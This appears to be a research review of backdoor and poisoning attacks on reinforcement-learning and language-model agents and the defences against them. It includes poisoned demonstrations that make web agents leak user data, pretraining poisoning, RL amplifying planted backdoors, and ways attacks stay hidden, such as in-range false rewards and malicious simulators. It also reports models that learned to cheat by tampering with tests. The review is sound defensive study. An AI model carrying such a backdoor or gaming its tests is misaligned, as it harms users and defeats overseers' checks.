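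Reward errors are far more dangerous when a model can learn to exploit them. In one reviewed experiment, a faulty verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, and the model's accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another false reward, which worked only half the time, had no such effect because the model didn't learn to exploit it. Instability isn't needed to explain the collapse in the first case, because the faulty rewards had changed the goal and made producing the word the best policy.

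*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) uses gradients to explain why a model can tolerate random label errors. Less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a question comes from that question, and the rest comes from others in the batch. Errors that push the update in unrelated directions largely cancel out, and randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels left the update's direction unchanged. Errors that push in the same direction add up, and a bigger batch doesn't remove them. A deliberate attacker wants errors that add up, so a model's tolerance of random mistakes is weak evidence of its resistance to poisoning.

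When rewards come from another model's judgement, the quality of that judgement still matters somewhat. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions and found that two inexpensive choices of judge came within one to three points of the best one on average. With a very weak judge, their smallest model ended up well below its untrained level on hard medical questions, although an 8-billion-parameter model still improved.

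Some of the apparent tolerance may also be an artefact of the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when trained with correct ones. When given the first 60% of a problem, the model could reproduce the rest for more than half of the benchmark problems, so it had probably seen them before. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

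### Poison in the demonstrations

A developer who builds an agent to browse websites or operate software often starts by having it imitate recorded demonstrations. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such recordings to plant a backdoor that leaks a user's information, so it was in place before any reinforcement learning. The table shows their results for web browsing with two kinds of trigger, meaningful text and a string of random-looking characters. Length is in tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads.

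| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, 100 tokens | 5% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Meaningful, 500 tokens | 5% | 90.9% | 16.0% |
| Random, 100 tokens | 5% | 8.4% | 21.6% |
| Random, 100 tokens | 25% | 59.0% | 11.4% |
| Random, 500 tokens | 25% | 67.9% | 19.4% |

Raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 25% made the short random trigger work more than half the time but cut task success from 21.6% to 11.4%. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that forcing the model to learn an unnatural trigger harms its general abilities. The usual trade-off between attack success and normal performance appears here because the trigger is hard to learn. The meaningful trigger achieved a much higher attack success rate with only a fifth as much poisoned data.

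The last row fits the trade-off less well. At 25%, the attack succeeded more often with the longer random trigger than with the shorter one, and the agent also completed far more tasks.

Task success here may also differ from normal performance. In another test, Boisvert and colleagues planted an action that sent the agent to a different website. Attack success was 69% and task success only 5%, which they attribute to the action taking the agent away from its task. This implies that the trigger was present when they measured task success. Part of the drop from 21.6% to 11.4% could therefore come from interrupted work rather than a loss of ability.

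Attack success can also jump suddenly. In tests with customer-service tools, the attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 poisoned examples and 97% of the time with 100, which was 2.5% of the data. An attacker above such a threshold gains almost nothing by adding more poisoned examples. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a similar jump in models trained on examples of written reasoning. Attack success rose from 0% to more than 80% at a poisoning rate of 2%, and benchmark scores stayed stable even at higher rates.

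### Clean training afterwards

Unlike Foley and colleagues' attacker, an attacker who plants a backdoor before reinforcement learning starts doesn't have to keep making new poison. The data used for reinforcement learning contain no poison that could disturb training, but training on clean data may erase the backdoor.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this on an agent trained with a 5% poisoning rate. They trained it further with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing the task.

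| Clean reinforcement learning | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 1 pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| 2 passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| 3 passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent's performance on its task improved by about 10 percentage points, and it kept the backdoor. The trigger never appeared during this stage, so the agent never leaked anything and the rewards did nothing to discourage leaking. Even if it had appeared, a reward for finishing the task wouldn't have penalised an agent that leaked information and then finished the task.

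A backdoor can also be planted earlier, during pre-training, and survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pre-train models of three sizes, then used clean data to train them as agents. With the more effective of two triggers, attack success for the largest model was 92.0% after training on examples, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. Final attack success for the smaller models was 51.9% and 13.1%. With the other trigger, attack success reached only 10.5% even for the largest model.

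These percentages count an attack as successful if the agent runs the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. If the success rate per attempt were the same for every request, a rate of about 8% would produce the 92.7% figure, so that figure isn't comparable with most others in this field. Poisoning had a negligible effect on normal performance. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the unpoisoned model scored 58.3%. However, Hu and colleagues tested poisoning rates only up to 0.1%, so their results show that light poisoning can be harmless to the model's abilities, but we don't know from them what heavy poisoning would do.

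Clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the backdoor made models pass questions to an outside service that the attacker controlled. Before reinforcement learning, the two models tested did this at most 0.2% of the time. Afterwards, they did it 40% to 98% of the time on questions like those in training and 13% to 30% on other questions.

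The behaviour spread because the service returned correct answers. If one answer in a group of four uses the service and is right while the other three are wrong, it gets a score of +1.73, and training makes the model more likely to use the service again. In one run with Qwen3-8B, the behaviour didn't appear for 144 training steps, then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. Another run started from a model with less poison in its examples, and the same training failed to strengthen the backdoor.

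In a version with a trigger, Qwen3-8B's use of the service on unfamiliar questions rose from about 1% to 30% when the trigger was present and stayed at zero when it wasn't. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, reached about 73% with the trigger but also used the service about 7% of the time without it.

Attack success and measured performance rose together in these experiments. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on unfamiliar questions without a trigger rose from roughly 10% to 30% as the backdoor grew stronger. This resembles the "up-right" result in Seaquest, where the target action suited the real task. But the improvement may not reflect the model's own ability, because the service had a lookup table that included the answers to the test questions. If the attacker switched the service off, accuracy might well drop.

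Reinforcement learning should strengthen a planted behaviour only if it earns more reward than the alternatives, and suppress it if it earns less. The effect on the model's real performance then depends on why the behaviour is rewarded. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models first learned from recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then trained in an environment where they could tamper with the tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their performance on the real task collapsed because tampering with the tests earned as much reward as solving the problem.

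## Whether good normal performance hides the attack

Most papers on targeted attacks call an attack stealthy if the poisoned agent earns about as much as a clean one when no trigger is present. In their paper on inception attacks, Rathbun and colleagues use the same formal measure as *SleeperNets*, the average difference in value between the two agents. They acknowledge that the most relevant definition of stealth may vary with the application, and chose this one because it is the most established. It measures damage well but is a weaker guide to what a victim would notice. The victim often has no clean agent for comparison, so even a large loss may pass as an ordinary result. But a victim who inspects rewards, records or action probabilities may detect an attack even if it doesn't reduce the agent's normal performance.

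### How large a drop has to be

Agents trained with identical settings can score very differently because of the random seed, which determines the chance events in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten such agents on a running-robot task, split into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds were different. Someone who suspected that one group had been poisoned could have mistaken this difference for strong evidence.

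Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of runs affects the risk of such mistakes. To compare clean and suspect agents, the approximate number of training runs needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/d)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the drop in return. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real drop.

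Suppose clean agents average 100 points and poisoning lowers that average by 10. To detect the drop, the victim needs about 98 runs per group if σ is 25, but only about 4 if σ is 5 (an exact test needs one or two more, because such small groups give a poor estimate of σ). Halving the drop quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives 16, 44 and 99 runs for differences of 5, 3 and 2 points when σ is 5.

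Few victims would train 98 agents to check one agent. With five runs per group and a σ of 25, they could reliably detect only drops of about 44 points or more. They might also misjudge σ. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, warns that a small number of seeds can understate the variance, and reports that the uncertainty in its results fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five.

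Often the victim has just one suspect agent. Testing it for more episodes measures its score more precisely, but doesn't show whether a low score is due to poison or an unlucky seed. Even a victim who knew the exact mean and standard deviation (σ) of clean agents' scores could reliably detect only a shortfall of at least about 2.8σ. That is 70 points if σ is 25, and 14 if σ is 5.

Instability therefore lowers a poisoned agent's normal performance and also makes the drop harder to notice. Foley and colleagues treated unstable training as an obstacle for the attacker, but on a task where training is already erratic, the attacker can also do more damage before anyone has good reason to be suspicious.

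In the study of malicious simulators, SleeperNets-C cut the average return on the Intersection task from 238 to 159, a drop that Rathbun and colleagues call "easily detectable". The standard deviation was 2 for clean agents and 138 for poisoned ones. Because the spreads are unequal, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ² in the formula, and the large spread among poisoned agents means that finding a drop of this size takes about 24 runs per group, while the study had five.

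For a victim with one agent, however, detection depends on that agent's score. Clean agents' scores varied so little that a score of 200 would be obviously abnormal, while 237 would look normal. If the spread of 138 reflects differences between agents, some poisoned agents were probably easy to detect and others almost impossible, and the average return describes neither group.

Daze lowered the return on the Waiter task from 441 to 393, an 11% drop, but the poisoned agents varied enough that confirming it would take about 28 runs per group. By contrast, the damage that TrojDRL-C did to Half Cheetah agents was obvious without a statistical test.

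### Checking the rewards

A victim can look for false rewards without measuring performance. In their paper on inception attacks, Rathbun and colleagues describe a rule that flags any reward below the task's minimum or above its maximum. In their small example task, the rule detects both TrojDRL and SleeperNets with no false alarms and no effect on the agent.

The rule doesn't detect attacks that keep false rewards within the normal range, as Q-Incept does. On Q\*bert, Q-Incept's false rewards looked the same as natural ones. The rule also fails if the attacker changes only observations, as in Foley and colleagues' attack, or only the simulator.

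A range check would also miss a false reward within the allowed range, such as 10 for handing over the warehouse robot's parcel. A victim who still has the reward function could recompute the correct reward for that state and action and find the error, unless the attacker had also falsified the recorded state or action to match.

Clipping limits what an attacker can do with large rewards, but it can also remove evidence of the attack. If the training program clips rewards before checking for outliers, it will never find any, so it has to check for them first.

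Rathbun and colleagues mention normalising alongside clipping as a way to erase false rewards, but normalising works only if it also caps them. Dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change the best policy, because a false reward of 40 is still forty times as large as a real reward of 1. It may even make learning harder. Suppose real rewards are 0 or 1 equally often, and an attacker replaces 0.5% of them with plus or minus 40. The standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 2.9, so dividing by it makes the real rewards nearly six times smaller than they would be without the attack.

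Clipping can also change the task. If the warehouse robot's program clips rewards at 1, shelving a parcel and handing it over both earn 1. Driving from the Dock is then worth about 0.86, since the robot has to wait a step and may fail, so handing over becomes the better choice. Even without any poisoning, the robot hands over every parcel, as an attacker might have wanted, and its true return drops from 8.59 to 5.

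### Comparing two records

If the environment keeps its own log on a separate machine, that log will differ from the agent's data at every step an outer-loop attacker edits. Inception attacks should be especially easy to find this way because they falsify actions too.

The victim doesn't have to compare everything. If a share β of the records is false, checking k of them at random finds at least one with probability

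1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, checking 1,000 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned record. At 0.0006%, the lowest rate in the *SleeperNets* experiments, the same chance requires checking about 500,000. Unlike a drop in return, a single mismatch between two records of the same episode is strong evidence of poisoning, because unaltered records should agree exactly.

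The same idea works against an attacker who changes observations on their way to the agent, if the victim records both what the environment sent and what the agent received. To detect forced actions, as in TrojDRL, the victim also needs to record the action the policy chose, since the environment's log contains only the action taken.

This check fails if an intruder can edit both logs. Rathbun and colleagues advise isolating training systems to make them very hard for intruders to reach, which would also protect the logs. A purchased or downloaded data set may have no independent log, or the attacker may have supplied the log.

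Comparing the simulator's log with the agent's data also fails to reveal the attack when the simulator is malicious. The two match because the simulator did produce those states. Rathbun and colleagues add that the victim can't collect clean data to compare against, since the environment itself is poisoned.

They recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the victim can search for malicious behaviour, but warn that the search could miss it. An attacker could hide Daze among the functions for domain randomisation, a standard technique in which the simulator randomly varies appearances and physics to prepare a robot for the real world. A few random actions or odd-looking images would then seem normal.

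Daze does leave traces. When the agent obeys the trigger, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger and doesn't move the simulation forward. When the agent disobeys, its next movements don't match the actions it chose. A victim could run the same actions in a second simulator and compare the results, but untampered simulators also differ somewhat, and domain randomisation adds more differences. In Hopper, the agent was punished with random actions in only 0.3% of its steps. Rathbun and colleagues think a detector would have to link the trigger, the target action and these periods of random behaviour, and they expect this to be hard to do without many false alarms.

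### Retraining a suspect agent

Defenders of image classifiers often retrain a suspect network to try to remove a backdoor. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues claim that such defences are ineffective in deep reinforcement learning because training is unstable. They tested two such defences on Acrobot and Pendulum, simple tasks in which the agent swings up a hinged object.

The first was fine-tuning, which continued training for one million steps in Acrobot and five million in Pendulum. It barely affected normal performance and gradually lowered attack success, but didn't remove the backdoor. The second, super-fine-tuning, varied the learning rate and did lasting damage to normal performance. The paper is inconsistent about its effect on the backdoor. The discussion reports that attack success fell faster than with fine-tuning, while the appendix reports a less pronounced reduction.

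This evidence is narrow for such a broad claim. Instability plausibly explains the harm from super-fine-tuning, but not why ordinary fine-tuning left the backdoor in place, since training stayed stable there. An agent that never encounters the trigger gets little training signal to change its response to it, as with the language-model agents that Boisvert and colleagues retrained on clean tasks. Ma and colleagues didn't test filtering out suspicious samples or pruning parts of the network, both of which they describe as unexplored for reinforcement learning.

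### Watching the agent's actions

Attackers have evaded defences that rely on spotting or removing the trigger, and Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, look at the agent's behaviour instead. They argue that a backdoor shifts an agent's action probabilities even when no trigger is present. Their method needs the average probability μ of each action in clean behaviour, and the spread σ of that probability. At every step, it computes a drift score from the current probabilities p:

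drift = ½ × sum over actions of [(p − μ)/σ]²

Suppose a clean warehouse robot has an average probability of 0.9 of driving and 0.1 of handing over, each with a spread of 0.05. If the suspect robot's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, both are two spreads from normal and the drift is 4. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, the drift is 256.

For detection, BehaviorGuard combines the average drift over a run with the share of steps whose drift is unusually rare. It raises an alarm if the result is above the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about one clean run in twenty should trigger a false alarm. For protection, once the drift has been high for five steps in a row, it replaces the agent's action half the time with the most common clean action at that point in an episode.

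The table shows the average scores in four Atari games for agents with TrojDRL backdoors, without and then with the defence.

| Game | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 → 465 | 33 → 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 → 775 | 114 → 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 → 1,673 | 141 → 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 → 18.5 | 2.1 → 18.2 |

BehaviorGuard restored performance in every game and showed no loss of performance when the trigger was absent. It also worked against attacks that keep rewards within the normal range, which a range check can't detect. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, it scored 1.09 against these attacks, compared with 0.72 for SHINE and 0.64 for BIRD, two defences that reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent.

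Surprisingly, Breakout agents under attack scored higher with the defence than the same agents did with no trigger, even though the replacement actions depend only on the step number and not on what is on the screen. The standard deviations in Breakout exceed 100 points, so chance may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues also report scores rather than how often the agent took the target action, so the table doesn't show how far attack success fell.

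The five-step delay makes the defence weak against brief triggers. If the target action is a sharp turn that takes one step, a car could crash before the defence intervenes.

BehaviorGuard also needs a trustworthy record of clean behaviour. Yu and colleagues assume that the victim has downloaded only a finished policy but has access to some clean runs or old logs. If these come from the suspect agent, they already include any drift that the backdoor causes without a trigger. If they come from another agent that is clean, the victim may not need the suspect one. A clean agent trained with another seed could also have unusual action probabilities, although Yu and colleagues tested several clean policies for each task.

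They call the drift inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. According to the theorems in *SleeperNets*, a poisoned agent can behave exactly like a clean one in normal states, at least if it learns perfectly. The drift may therefore come from imperfect learning or from spillover between normal and triggered states. Spillover would be useful to a defender, since it could be visible in the action probabilities even if it were too small to lower the return. However, Ma and colleagues found that their poisoned and clean agents visited nearly the same states and that plots of their neuron activity were indistinguishable. These comparisons could easily have missed small changes in probability, so their results don't necessarily conflict with the drift.

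The direction of the drift also varies between settings. Drift scores were more spread out for poisoned agents than for clean ones in single-agent games, but less spread out in competitive games. Yu and colleagues haven't tested attackers who try to keep the drift small, and they note that the method may need recalibrating when opponents or policies change.

### Searching for triggers before deployment

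*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats detection as a planning problem. It tries possible triggers in a simulator, measures how much each lowers the agent's reward, and concentrates on variations of the most damaging ones. A trigger can be a patch in an image or a series of moves by an opponent. The search needs no clean data and no access to the agent's parameters.

The table shows how often the search found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes, compared with PolicyCleanse, an older method that trains a second agent to look for triggers. The last three rows come from a simulated mobile phone network.

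| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race | 99.7% | 60.9% |
| Ant race | 94.6% | 59.5% |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 90.6% | 48.4% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 73.5% | 12.1% |

The search found no triggers in clean agents. Chen and colleagues admit it can miss rare ones and suggest repeating it with different seeds.

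Once the agent is in use, Plan2Cleanse checks for inputs close to the triggers it has found. When one appears, it simulates several alternative actions and picks the one with the best expected result. In the Humanoid race, this raised the agent's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably came from planning ahead rather than from neutralising the backdoor. In the Ant race, the defended agent won 31.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for an agent retrained with PolicyCleanse.

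In Breakout, the defence raised the score under attack from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 when no trigger was present. In Pong, it raised the score from 0.03 to 0.95 out of 1. Without a trigger, the defence never intervened and neither game's score changed. As with BehaviorGuard, these figures measure recovered performance, and the agent may still take the target action where it does little harm.

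Because the search looks for lost reward, it would be a poor way to find a backdoor that makes a web-browsing agent leak information and then finish its task. The defender could add a penalty for leaking, but would first have to suspect that behaviour. The search also relies on a simulator that hasn't been tampered with. In a simulator poisoned with Daze, the agent loses no reward by obeying the trigger, so the search might find nothing wrong.

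### The cost of a defence

Defences can also reduce normal performance. Yu and colleagues tested PD, a defence that keeps only the patterns in each observation that also appear in clean data. With no trigger present, PD cut the score from 445 to 212 in Breakout, from 722 to 282 in Space Invaders and from 1,663 to 902 in Seaquest. Many of the attacks described earlier reduced normal performance less.

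Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. In Breakout, PD lowers the score by 233 points when there is no trigger and raises it by 188, from 33 to 221, when there is one. It therefore raises the average score only if the agent is under attack more than about 55% of the time. A victim who fears a single catastrophic crash might accept the loss even if attacks are rarer.

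The drop in normal performance also varies a lot between tests of the same defence. When Chen and colleagues tried PD, it lowered the score without a trigger by only 6% in Breakout and 3% in Pong. Neural Cleanse, a method borrowed from image classification, lowered the Breakout score by 43% in one study and 64% in the other.

BehaviorGuard and Plan2Cleanse mostly avoid this loss because they leave the agent alone until they detect something suspicious, but they require extra computation. BehaviorGuard took 19 minutes to calibrate and lengthened a 14-minute test run by about 18%. Plan2Cleanse simulated 2,000 steps for every decision it replanned in the Humanoid race. In the simpler phone network, it simulated 50 steps, and each decision took about 26 milliseconds.
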